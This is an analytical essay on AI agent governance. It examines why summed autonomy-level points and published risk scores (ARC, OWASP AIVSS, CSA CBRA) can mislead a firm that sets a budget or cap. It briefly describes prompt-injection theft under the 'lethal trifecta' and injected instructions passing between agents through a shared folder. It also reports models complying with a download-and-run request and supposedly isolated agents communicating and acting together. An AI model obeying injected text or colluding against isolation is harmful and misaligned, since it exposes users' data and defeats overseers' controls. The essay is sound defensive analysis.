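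*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) examines surveys in which people choose answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". If happiness follows a bell curve in each of two groups but is more spread out in one, stretching the top of the scale raises the more varied group's average relative to the other's, because it has more people at the top. Stretching the bottom lowers its relative average. Some recoding of this kind will always reverse the order of the two averages. Portfolios A and B changed places in the same way, since B's grants are at the extremes and A's are all in the middle.

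Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research, including the observation that Americans have not become happier as the country has grown richer. Under the bell-curve assumption, average happiness falls slightly as income per head rises. In their empirical appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018), Bond and Lang stretch the lower end of the scale. The relation turns positive when the number that controls the stretch reaches about 0.68, but becomes statistically significant at the 10% level only at 1.87. They acknowledge that some findings need more drastic recoding than others, and this matters because a result that only a bizarre coding can reverse may still be good enough to act on.

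### How uneven must the steps be?

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) uses an index to measure how drastic a recoding has to be. The index is the standard deviation of the step sizes between neighbouring categories, divided by the largest standard deviation possible for a scale of the same length and range. It is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole range.

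One study measured how uneven survey scales are by asking 1,127 people in the US and UK to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Respondents then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had considered the eleven answers to be. The average index was 0.174 after excluding people who failed the checks and correcting for those who barely moved the sliders. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal. Other methods mostly gave values between 0.12 and 0.17.

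Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. If the answers can be coded with any numbers that keep their order, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that something that seemed to raise wellbeing now seems to lower it. If the steps between answers can be no more uneven than roughly the average respondent's, the share falls to 25%. Such reversals almost disappear among the main results that were statistically significant. This is good evidence for Norman's side of the dispute, at least on whether one thing raises or lowers another.

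Effect sizes are much less secure. Kaiser and Lepinteur calculate how much extra income would make up for the wellbeing that an unemployed person loses. In a large US survey, with equal steps, this is about $226,000 a year at the median income. If the index may be as high as 0.20, the amount ranges from about $186,000 to $312,000. Unemployment lowers wellbeing under all these codings, but the income needed to compensate for it depends heavily on the coding.

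A level-points budget sets exchange rates between agents, for example by counting two level 2 agents as equal to one level 4 agent. These rates may be badly wrong even if the scale is only mildly uneven and the total usually shows which of two portfolios has more autonomy.

### From prediction to a cap

Dawes's defence probably applies best to comparisons that nobody has tried to influence. In a firm that has never announced a cap, departments with more agents will tend to have more grants at every level, so most reasonable step sizes will put the departments in a similar order. An auditor could use the total to decide which departments to visit first. Dawes notes that even universities that selected students with such formulas used them as a first screen.

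Dawes could check each sum against grades, ratings or diagnoses, but nobody appears to have tested whether totals of autonomy levels predict an organisation's losses. Using these totals even as a screen therefore assumes that the levels track something worth auditing.

A cap also undermines the condition that makes equal weights work. Among portfolios that use exactly 12 points, the counts at or above the five levels add up to 12, so one count can be higher only if others are lower. Dawes mentions a similar problem with admitted students, whose test scores and grades tend to be negatively correlated, presumably because students who were weak in one usually needed to be strong in the other to get in. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y drops from 0.80 to 0.50. At −0.8, it is zero. The step sizes therefore matter most among portfolios close to the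 cap, which is where the firm needs the total to be reliable.

Correlations also describe performance over many cases. Dawes defends them on the grounds that most social choices involve picking the best of several options, so a good ranking is enough. But a cap is used to accept or refuse a single portfolio. A high correlation doesn't show where to set the cap, and the total can still badly underrate the portfolio the firm adopts.

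The firm may well adopt that portfolio, because the people bound by the cap choose what goes under it. Eight different mixes of four grants total exactly 12 under the usual coding. If the potential harm doubles with each level, so that the right coding is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, those mixes have true totals from 16 to 34. Managers choosing among them at random would average about 23. But an agent that works without supervision saves the most staff time, so managers have a reason to choose two grants at level 5 and two at level 1, which is Portfolio B, with a true total of 34. They could arrive at this mix without intending to get around the rule, just by using their points where they gain most.

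### A tolerance check

A firm can at least work out how uneven the steps between levels would have to be to reverse a particular comparison. From here on, Portfolio C refers to four grants at levels 4, 4, 3 and 3, not the earlier five-grant portfolio. C totals 14 and B, with levels 5, 5, 1 and 1, totals 12, but neither dominates the other.

| Level | Grants in C at or above the level | Grants in B at or above the level | Difference |
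|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Multiplying each difference by its step size gives C's lead:

C − B = 2s₂ + 2s₃ − 2s₅

C therefore stays ahead as long as the step to level 5 is smaller than the steps to levels 2 and 3 combined. This is guaranteed if every step is less than twice as large as every other, because s₅ is then less than both 2s₂ and 2s₃, and so less than s₂ + s₃. C can lose its lead if one step is at least twice as large as another. The coding 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 gives both portfolios 14 points, and 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 puts B ahead by 16 to 14.

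The same check works for any two portfolios. Call the one with the higher total the leader. The comparison's tolerance is the sum of the differences in the leader's favour divided by the sum of the differences against it. Here those sums are 4 and 2, so the tolerance is 2. The leader stays ahead under every coding in which the ratio of the largest step to the smallest is below the tolerance. This limit is exact because the worst coding makes every step that favours the leader as small as possible and every step that counts against it as large as possible. If the leader dominates the other portfolio, there are no differences against it and the tolerance is unlimited.

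A tolerance of 2 is not very reassuring, because a two-point lead could disappear if a firm's levels were only as uneven as an ordinary survey scale. On Kaiser and Lepinteur's index, the least uneven coding that makes C and B tie is 1, 3, 5, 8, 12, which gives each of them 26 points. That coding scores 0.174, the same as the average for Kaiser and Lepinteur's survey respondents. The match is a coincidence, and a scale of feelings is poor evidence about levels of supervision.

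The firm may also know something about the steps that matter. In the user-role scheme of Feng and colleagues, C's lead over B depends on whether moving the user from approver to observer gives up less control than moving the user from operator to consultant. That may well be true for an agent that sorts press cuttings. But if the agent makes payments nobody can recover, losing approval could easily be the larger change, and the firm shouldn't rely on C's higher total.

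A cap needs something to compare the portfolio with. Suppose the firm set its cap at 12 after deciding that Portfolio A, with four grants at level 3, was the most it would accept. It can then report the tolerance of every new portfolio against A. These three all total 10 points:

| Levels in the new portfolio | Differences in A's favour | Differences against A | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
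| 4, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | Unlimited |

All three appear to leave two points to spare. The last is below A however the levels are coded, but the first is certain to be below A only if every step is less than twice as large as any other.

Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend that researchers report their usual estimate, whether any recoding can reverse it and, if so, how uneven the steps between levels must be to do so. A report to a risk committee could do the same in one line: "10 points against a cap of 12, with levels coded 1 to 5; below reference portfolio A if every step is less than twice as large as any other." The committee can then discuss whether it believes that condition holds.

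When two portfolios differ in size, the calculation also has to include the first step, from no grant to level 1. Fifteen grants at level 1 total 15, one point more than C. They have 11 more grants than C at or above level 1, but C's counts at the higher levels add up to 10, so the tolerance is only 11/10, or 1.1. If the steps above level 1 are a tenth larger than the first, the lead disappears. With a tolerance that low, the firm would do better to ignore the totals and decide whether it prefers fifteen agents that draft or four that mostly act by themselves.

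## Deciding what counts as one grant and how grants combine

Even if a firm knew the exact distance between every two levels, its total would still depend on how it divides its agents' work into grants. If a clerk now approves every payment the invoice agent makes, the agent is at level 4 in the user-role scheme of Feng and colleagues. The firm can enter "handle invoices" as one grant, for 4 points, or enter reading, drafting and paying as three grants, for 12 points. The agent may do exactly the same things either way, but under a cap of 12 points, the single grant uses a third of the budget and the three grants use all of it.

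### Splitting and bundling

Dividing a level-4 grant into three parts triples its points, because each part is still at level 4. Levels behave more like temperature than length. Three pieces cut from a 12-foot rope still add up to 12 feet, but if someone pours a pot of tea into three cups, each cup is about as hot as the pot was, and it makes no sense to add their temperatures.

The parts may also belong at different levels. The clerk approves payments but has no say in how the agent reads or drafts, so a careful reviewer might put reading and drafting at level 5 and paying at level 4, for a total of 14 points. This more accurate entry uses more than three times as many points as the vague one, which gives a manager who is short of points a good reason to choose the vague entry.

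Counts of grants have the same weakness, even though they don't depend on how the firm codes its levels. Splitting "handle invoices" into three level-4 grants raises the count at or above each of levels 1 to 4 from one to three. The split register then dominates the bundled one and has a higher total under every coding, although no agent has gained a permission. So dominance is informative only if the firm divided the work by the same rule in both portfolios.

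### Four possible units

A firm could fix the unit by tool, by task, by credential or by accountable owner. Suppose the invoice agent uses a mail connector and an accounting system, logs in to both with one service account, and answers to one finance manager. If every entry is at level 4, the four rules give these totals:

| Unit | Entries | Level points | What could change the total without changing the agent's permissions |
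|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 2 | 8 | The vendor splits the accounting tool into three |
| Task | 3 | 12 | A manager describes the work more broadly |
| Credential | 1 | 4 | The security team issues a separate login for each system |
| Accountable owner | 1 | 4 | Two people share the finance manager's job |

Tools are the easiest to count because the software already lists them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) rates each tool's risk as low if it only reads and medium or high if it can send, delete, share or pay. But one tool can do many things. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes a connector to the code-sharing site GitHub that could read public messages from strangers, open private code and publish changes. A register that lists grants by tool would record all of this as one entry. It would also omit what *Security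 Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls ambient authority, the privileges an agent has because of where it runs. For example, an agent on a server with access to the payroll database can reach that database without a payroll tool.

A credential is the password, key or token with which an agent logs in. Security staff usually track credentials already, and cancelling one ends the access it gave. However, the same login might let an agent both look up an invoice and pay it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent may take, and tells security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for.

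Counting by owner makes it clear whom to ask about an agent, but an owner with twenty agents would use no more of the budget than an owner with one. If the firm fixes this by counting each of the owner's agents separately, the unit is now the agent. Owners are more useful for dividing a budget between departments than for measuring how much of it each department uses.

The task is probably the best of the four, because a level describes a person's part in a task. But a task can be defined broadly, as "handle invoices", or narrowly, as "pay invoices". The firm can reduce this problem by listing task types before any requests arrive, and by separating two activities whenever it could sensibly approve one and refuse the other. Reading, drafting and paying are separate tasks by this test, but so are paying domestic suppliers and paying foreign ones, so the firm still has to decide where to stop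 dividing. A fixed list lets it compare its totals from year to year, but not with those of a firm that uses a different list.

Official guidance doesn't define what counts as one grant either. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), advises organisations to select suitable use cases, limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and hold people accountable at significant checkpoints. A firm can follow this advice by recording each task's tools, credentials and owner in its register. These details describe one grant, so the firm shouldn't count them as further grants.

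### Ten payments or ten thousand

The invoice agent's grant counts as 4 points whether the agent makes ten payments a month or ten thousand. If the agent gets one payment in 500 wrong, the clerk has to catch about one error every four years at the lower volume and twenty a month at the higher one.

Volume also affects how much an approval is worth. A clerk who spends 160 hours a month only on approving 10,000 payments has about 58 seconds for each. That is enough for some payments, but a clerk who has to open the invoice, find the order and compare the bank details will soon start skipping steps, and the register won't show which steps were skipped.

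When an agent runs as several copies, it is again unclear what counts as one grant. If ten copies share the 10,000 payments, the firm could record one grant worth 4 points or ten grants worth 40 in total. Counting copies would reflect volume only if each copy did about the same amount of work, and one fast agent can do the work of ten slow ones.

A firm can write a limit into the grant, such as "up to 200 payments a month, each with a clerk's approval", and treat any increase as a new request. This is worth doing even without a budget, but it doesn't fix the budget total, because grants for 200 and 2,000 payments still count as 4 points each.

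### Dangerous combinations

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the text they are reading, so an attacker can email an agent instructions to forward the user's password-reset messages. This attack, called prompt injection, can steal data only if all three conditions hold. The attacker needs untrusted content to reach the agent, private data to steal, and external communication to get the data out.

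What a permission to send email contributes therefore depends on the agent's other permissions:

| Other permissions in force | What sending email adds to the risk of this attack |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Read private files | Nothing, because the attacker can't give the agent instructions |
| Read messages from strangers | Nothing, because the agent has no private data |
| Both | The theft becomes possible |

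The table concerns only this attack. Reading private files and sending email is still one of Muruaga's forbidden combinations.

Assigning each permission a fixed number of points cannot reproduce the table. If sending email gets zero points because it adds no risk in some rows, it also gets zero in the last row, where it does add risk. A firm could assign one point to each of the three permissions and cap the total at 2. This would block the trifecta, but it would also block an agent that may read three private folders and do nothing else.

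Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found attacks of this kind. The vendors quickly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data could leave by, and left the agent's other powers in place. Customers who combine tools from several vendors have no one to close that route for them.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) states the general point formally. Suppose capabilities u₁ and u₂ together make a forbidden capability f possible, but neither does alone. An agent with only one of them is safe, but an agent with u₁ and an agent with u₂ can reach f together. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. The example is still useful for judging a budget because it shows that two agents can be unsafe together even when each was assigned the right level and reviewed correctly.

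### How common are they?

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for such combinations among "skills", which are downloadable bundles of instructions and scripts for agents. They collected 1,520 skills from a public registry and used an automatic scanner to check for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They also defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. On their own, 651 skills had none of these combinations. The scanner flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills because the two skills together had at least one forbidden combination.

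Most of the matches were false alarms. A person checked 200 of them with the help of two AI models, and the results suggest that about 18% of all matches were real risks. Some pairs match several patterns, so the share of pairs at risk is lower still. Wang and colleagues estimate it at about 4%, or 8,600 pairs, which depends on their assumption about how the real risks overlap. Even 4% is a lot for a firm that reviews permissions one at a time, because it would miss all of these pairs.

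A dangerous pair of skills doesn't always lead to a dangerous act. For a selected set of pairs, Wang and colleagues asked Anthropic models directly to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to comply in all 39 trials and fully complied in 36, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test, compliance was highest when no skills were installed. Whether an agent uses the access its installed skills give it therefore depends largely on the model. A firm that wants to limit what its agents could do should still count the pair, particularly if it may switch models later.

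Another search, *ChainFuzzer* (2026), tested 20 agent applications and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool. The method was built to find flaws in chains of tools, so it may overstate their share, but a firm that tested each tool separately would have missed most of these vulnerabilities.

Grants can also interact without sharing any sensitive data. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes how a finding from one step can be treated as permission in the next. In the invoice case, one agent might check each invoice and write "this request appears documented". A second agent, which is allowed to pay only approved invoices, could take that sentence as approval. Both agents would have kept to their tasks as they understood them, but the invoice would be paid without involving the clerk.

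### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits combinations directly. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta gives the example of an email assistant with all three. The developer could remove just one of them by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or having a person check each draft to an unfamiliar recipient.

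The rule doesn't add up grants, although it resembles a budget of two points. An agent with ten permissions to read private data has one property, just like an agent with one such permission. The invoice agent has all three properties, because it reads documents from outside, has access to the firm's accounts and sends money. It satisfies the rule as long as the clerk really approves each payment. If the firm lets it pay invoices under $500 without approval, as in the earlier version of the example, the small payments break the rule, even though that change adds at most one level point.

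The idea comes from web browsers. According to Willison (2025, in *Chromium Docs*), the developers of the Chromium browser have had a similar rule since 2019. It allows at most two of these three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privileges.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's version because his own three conditions cover only data theft, whereas "changes something" also covers damage such as deleted files. He then pointed out, commenting as simonw in *New prompt injection papers*, that an agent that reads untrustworthy inputs and can change things may do harm without any private data, so at least one of the permitted pairs isn't safe. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

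Meta also warns that the rule doesn't deal with spam, agents' own mistakes or users who confirm warnings without reading them. Spam and mistakes get worse as agents do more, so a firm that adopted the rule would still need to limit how much its agents do.

### Grants that overlap

Two grants can also carry less risk together than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose an agent may pay suppliers from an account that holds $10,000, and a second agent then gets the same permission for the same account. The second grant may make a loss more likely, but the most the firm can lose from the account is still $10,000. Even so, the second grant uses as many level points as the first. A grant could even reduce the danger. Letting an agent freeze suspicious payments without asking anyone could do this, but the agent would have a high autonomy level, so the firm would still have to use points on it.

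Adding the sizes of two grants can overstate the total access, even when each size is measured exactly, because the grants can overlap. If one grant covers 1,000 files and another covers 300 of the same files, together they cover 1,000 files, not 1,300.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) avoids double counting by treating an agent's reach as a set of possible actions. An action that two grants both allow appears in the set once, and splitting a grant does not change the set. Parisel then sets an "individual-autonomy budget", which limits the distance between the two actions in the set that are furthest apart. Each additional layer of the organisation that two resources share divides the distance by four, and the sensitivity of the resources can multiply it by up to two.

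In Parisel's invented company, the distance limit is 0.5. One agent can write audit evidence in the compliance department and read legal records in the corporate division. Those resources are 0.875 apart, so the agent exceeds the limit with only two permissions. An agent with fifty permissions inside the finance department would pass, because no two resources there are more than 0.0625 apart. The measure therefore handles overlapping permissions well but deals badly with permissions that accumulate. It also gives a distance of zero between reading a record and changing it, since both actions concern the same resource. Parisel states that it doesn't measure how serious an action is.

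### The condition for adding

All these cases violate one condition. Let v(S) be how much a portfolio S has of whatever the firm wants to limit, such as possible loss, with v = 0 for an empty portfolio. Addition requires that for each grant g, the difference

v(S with g added) − v(S)

is the same for every portfolio S that doesn't already contain g. In other words, a grant's contribution must not depend on which other grants are in force.

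If each grant contributes the same amount regardless of which other grants are in the portfolio, the total is the sum of what each would contribute alone, because the firm can start from an empty portfolio and add its grants one at a time. If the contribution of even one grant varies, no list of fixed amounts gives the right total for every portfolio. In the trifecta, the third permission contributes more than it would alone, and with a shared bank account, the second grant contributes less.

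Level points always meet the condition, since a level-4 grant adds 4 to any register. That doesn't show that the total is sound, because the condition has to hold for the thing the firm wants to limit, and checking the arithmetic can't establish that.

Some grants are probably close to independent. An agent that sorts press cuttings in one office and an agent that schedules cleaning in another may share no data, systems or money, so their possible losses can reasonably be added. The firm could also bundle grants that interact into one entry and assess them together. Bundling is justified here, but the firm has to assess the combined entry directly because it can't derive that assessment from the levels of the individual grants. If most of the firm's agents share a mailbox and a document store, the entry might include nearly every grant.

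Checking every combination by hand isn't practical, because forty grants form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. It is much easier to record which of Meta's three properties each grant has and look for agents whose grants cover all three.

### Agents that affect one another

Assessing agents one at a time isn't enough if they can pass information to each other. One agent might read messages from strangers and save summaries in a shared folder. Another might read the folder, look up private files and send email. If the firm treats its own folder as trustworthy, each agent counts as having only two of Meta's properties. But an attacker's instructions can still pass from the first agent to the second inside a summary.

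Parisel's method includes such links. One agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages, as long as their actions are far enough apart to matter. An agent's reach then includes the permissions of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. In the invented company, an agent in finance has a span of about 0.055 on its own. It can write to a queue read by an agent with access to a signing key in engineering, and including that agent's permissions raises the span to about 0.219. The calculation is deliberately cautious and counts a link even if neither agent has ever influenced the other.

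Caution seems reasonable here. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them then acted together. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, also named the interconnectedness of agents as a source of new risks when it announced joint guidance with five other national agencies.

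A new connection between two agents can extend what both can do, but it uses no level points because neither agent has received a grant. A register should therefore list the folders, queues and message channels that agents share, and whatever is supposed to keep other agents apart.

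## Checking published scores that add or multiply ranks

Instead of level points, a firm could count a risk score for each agent against its budget. Several organisations publish risk scores that combine autonomy with factors the levels leave out, such as the sensitivity of the data. But reviewers usually produce these scores by ranking an agent on several scales and adding or multiplying the ranks, so the objections to level points may apply to them too.

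An auditor can check a score that adds or multiplies ranks with little more than the published formula and its worked examples. Useful checks include recalculating the examples, changing only the autonomy rank to see how much the score changes, and looking for two very different agents with the same score.

### An average that never changes the result

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, ask reviewers to score an agent as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on twelve dimensions. These include how many people a failure could affect, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, and how long its memory lasts. Autonomy, another of the twelve, scores 1 if a person takes part in every action, 2 if the agent acts and a person can intervene, and 3 if nobody oversees it in real time. Reviewers enter autonomy a second time as a level from 1 to 5 in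 the user-role scheme of Feng and colleagues.

The method adds the scores and divides by the number of dimensions that apply to the agent. It then assigns one of three tiers, and higher tiers require stricter controls.

| Tier | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 Low | Every dimension scores 1, and the average is below 1.5 |
| 2 Medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. User-role levels 3 and 4 also lift a "borderline" agent from low to medium |
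| 3 High | Any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at user-role level 5 |

The average never decides the tier. If every dimension scores 1, the average is 1, so the second condition for Tier 1 is redundant. If the average is 1.5 or more, at least one dimension scores 2 or 3, and that score already puts the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3. Apart from the rules about user-role levels, the tier is the highest of the twelve scores.

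The rule for borderline agents doesn't fix the problem with the average. Liu and colleagues don't define "borderline", and the printed rules leave no gap between low and medium. Twelve scores of 1 average 1, and changing one of them to 2 raises the average to only 1.08 but makes the agent medium. The rule can matter only if an agent that scores all 1s counts as borderline, and then the user-role level determines the tier.

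The worked examples, which describe typical agents of seven types, fit this reading:

| Type of agent | User-role level | Total | Average | Highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 28 | 2.33 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | 3 | 25 | 2.08 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical agent | 5 | 23 | 1.92 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision support | 1–2 | 17 | 1.42 | 3 | 3 |
| Transaction agent | 3 | 15 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
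| Coding assistant that only completes code | 1 | 14 | 1.17 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | 14 | 1.17 | 2 | 2 |

In every row, the tier equals the highest score. Liu and colleagues say they keep the average because it separates medium from low, but all three medium agents have averages below 1.5. Elsewhere they expect a coding assistant that only makes suggestions to be in Tier 1, where the average alone would put it, but their worked example puts it in Tier 2 because it remembers the session and may see confidential code.

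Using the highest score is better than averaging because the result doesn't depend on which numbers stand for the ranks, as long as their order is kept, and eleven harmless properties can't hide a dangerous one. But it assumes that a "high" on one dimension is as serious as a "high" on any other. For example, the autonomous agent and the decision-support system are both in Tier 3, although the agent works without a person and the decision-support system only advises one. The decision-support system is there because some systems of its type handle regulated data. Both would need rigorous controls, such as third-party validation, and might need board approval.

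The tiers are also very unequal in size. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each give 531,441 combinations. One of them is in Tier 1, 4,095 are in Tier 2 if the agent is below user-role level 5, and the remaining 99% are in Tier 3. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but none of the seven examples is in Tier 1.

One disputed score can move an agent to another tier. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as agents that can carry out financial or commercial actions, and their rubric gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". Their transaction agent gets a 1 for authority to act, which is the score for a system that only reads or advises. Correcting this to 3 raises the agent's total from 15 to 17 and moves it from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Their agent profiles are illustrations, and they acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently.

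They also expect critics to find the method too restrictive. They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards. That is a reasonable defence of a rule for deciding which agents need a closer look. It doesn't help with a budget, because a system of several agents takes the highest tier among them, so adding more agents at or below that tier doesn't change the system's tier.

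### OWASP's uplift

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, has a scoring system for security flaws in AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced its version 0.8 in March. The calculation starts from the flaw's score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. It then adds an "uplift" for the features of the agent:

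uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

score = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0 for absent, 0.5 for partial or 1 for full. T reflects how far attackers have got with exploiting the flaw, from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for one under attack. M is 1 if the firm's safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

Autonomy is one of the ten factors. It scores 0 if a person is always involved, 0.5 if the agent acts alone only where little is at stake, and 1 if it acts alone in live or critical systems. Going from 0 to 1 therefore raises the final score by at most a tenth of the difference between the CVSS score and 10, which is very little if the flaw is already severe.

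In OWASP's first example, an attacker tricks an agent into using its code tools to infect a firm's internal systems. With a CVSS score of 9.4, F of 9, T of 0.97 and M of 1, the flaw scores 9.92, which rounds to 9.9. If a person had to approve every action, autonomy would be 0 and F would be 8, so the score would be 9.87, which also rounds to 9.9.

A reviewer might object that human approval is a safeguard and belongs in M. If it counts as a strong safeguard, the score falls from 9.9 to 6.6. The same approval step can therefore lower the score by 3.3 points or not at all, depending on where the reviewer enters it. The lower score is also well below the flaw's CVSS score, which OWASP describes as the "baseline risk floor".

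Two of OWASP's other examples have the same factor total. In one, several agents run in parallel and a programming mistake leaves gaps in their logs. In the other, an attacker slowly talks an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers.

| Factor | Agents with missing logs | Manipulated assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Powerful tools | 1 | 0 |
| Control through natural language | 0 | 1 |
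| Use of context | 0 | 1 |
| Unpredictability | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | 1 | 1 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 1 |
| Changing identity | 0.5 | 0 |
| Work with other agents | 1 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total (F) | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The agents with missing logs act alone and have powerful tools, while the assistant has no tools and needs a person to keep talking to it. Their final scores, 8.3 and 7.1, differ only because the two flaws have different CVSS scores, 5.3 and 2.1.

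The tie also depends on counting "partial" as exactly half of "full". If partial counted as 0.25, the totals would be 5.75 for the agents with missing logs and 6.25 for the assistant. If it counted as 0.75, they would be 7.25 and 6.75, and the order would be reversed. In another example, where an employee poisons the database that a public-relations agent relies on, counting partial as 0.6 instead of 0.5 raises the score from 8.9 to 9.0, which moves it from "High" to "Critical".

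In a section on ordinal and interval scales, OWASP warns that equal differences between scores need not mean equal differences in harm. It advises users not to average scores across findings, and to rely on the severity bands instead of the decimals. This is good advice, and it rules out adding the scores into a budget. However, F ÷ 10 is itself an average of ten ordinal values, so the warning also applies to the formula. Using the bands doesn't avoid the problem, because the formula determines which band a flaw falls in. The bands also separate the ten examples rather poorly, with seven rated Critical and three rated High.

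The list of factors may be more useful than the total. OWASP points out that if the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, patching the flaw will do little, and the firm should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory. Someone following that advice has to look at the individual factors. The AIVSS team is also working on decision trees, for use alongside the scores, that would lead a reviewer through a series of questions to an action.

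### What CVSS changed

There has been a similar dispute over CVSS. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* calls it "the standard language" for how severe a flaw looks, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University criticised the formula in earlier versions for doing arithmetic with ranked categories. A reviewer chose a category such as "low" or "high" for each property of a flaw, and the formula turned those choices into numbers without good justification for the values used.

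The designers of version 4.0, which OWASP requires, instead sorted the possible combinations of ratings into groups and asked experts to compare the groups by severity. Experts who judge whole combinations can account for how one property makes another worse, which fixed points for each property cannot do. The experts may still be wrong, but they are at least judging severity, whereas a formula's weights can easily go unexamined.

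Such comparisons still produce only a ranking, so *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an online tool for ranking flaws by the OWASP factors, sorts CVSS scores into bins and does no arithmetic with them. OWASP's formula subtracts the CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the result, which again treats an expert ranking as an amount.

### Multiplying four ranks

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) uses multiplication throughout:

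risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the firm depends on the system, permission is what the system can read, change or run, and impact is the most harm one incident could plausibly cause. The autonomy score ranges from systems that only recommend to systems that chain tools, start jobs or create further agents. It also rises with long-lived memory and falls with enforced approvals and rollbacks, so it already covers more than the person's role.

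In the published example, an agent that can change access policies in a live system scores 3 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permission and 3 for impact. The product is 54, but the printed score is 48. No four scores from 1 to 3 can multiply to 48, because 48 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 and so needs at least five such scores. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), which previewed the method, also gives 48. The method's text mentions a five-point scale, but its scoring table has only 1, 2 and 3, so the 48 may be left over from another version of the scale.

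The Alliance gives no cut-offs for turning a score into a tier, so it is hard to tell whether the error matters. It describes the low, medium and high risk tiers by how bad the consequences of a failure could be, so a reviewer could assign a tier without multiplying anything.

Autonomy can also count twice in the product, because the Alliance tells reviewers to judge impact "given the permissions and autonomy you granted". If a firm adds approvals that lower both an agent's autonomy score and its impact score from 3 to 2, the product falls to four-ninths of its earlier value, although the firm has made only one change.

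The Alliance presents this sensitivity as an advantage, since small improvements to autonomy or permissions can greatly reduce the total. But the size of the reduction depends on the numbers assigned to the ranks. Going from high to medium autonomy cuts the score by a third, and going from medium to low cuts it by half. If the ranks were coded 1, 2, 4 instead, each step would cut it by half. The rank descriptions don't show which coding better matches the fall in risk.

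Recoding can also change which system looks worse. If one system scores 2, 2, 2 and 1 and another scores 3, 3, 1 and 1, their products are 8 and 9, so the second looks worse. If low, medium and high are coded 1, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the products become 27 and 16, and the first looks worse.

An insurer can multiply the chance of an accident by its cost because both are on ratio scales, but the Alliance's scores are only ranks.

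Two invented systems show what an equal score can hide:

| System | Criticality | Autonomy | Permission | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends medication doses to doctors | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Runs the staff intranet by itself | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |

The Alliance names recommending medication doses as an example of high-risk AI, and few people would put a staff intranet in the same class. Recoding the ranks can't separate the two systems if all four scales use the same coding, because each has one low, one medium and two high ranks. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to decide whether a high rank for criticality is worse than a high rank for autonomy, but the formula treats the two as equal.

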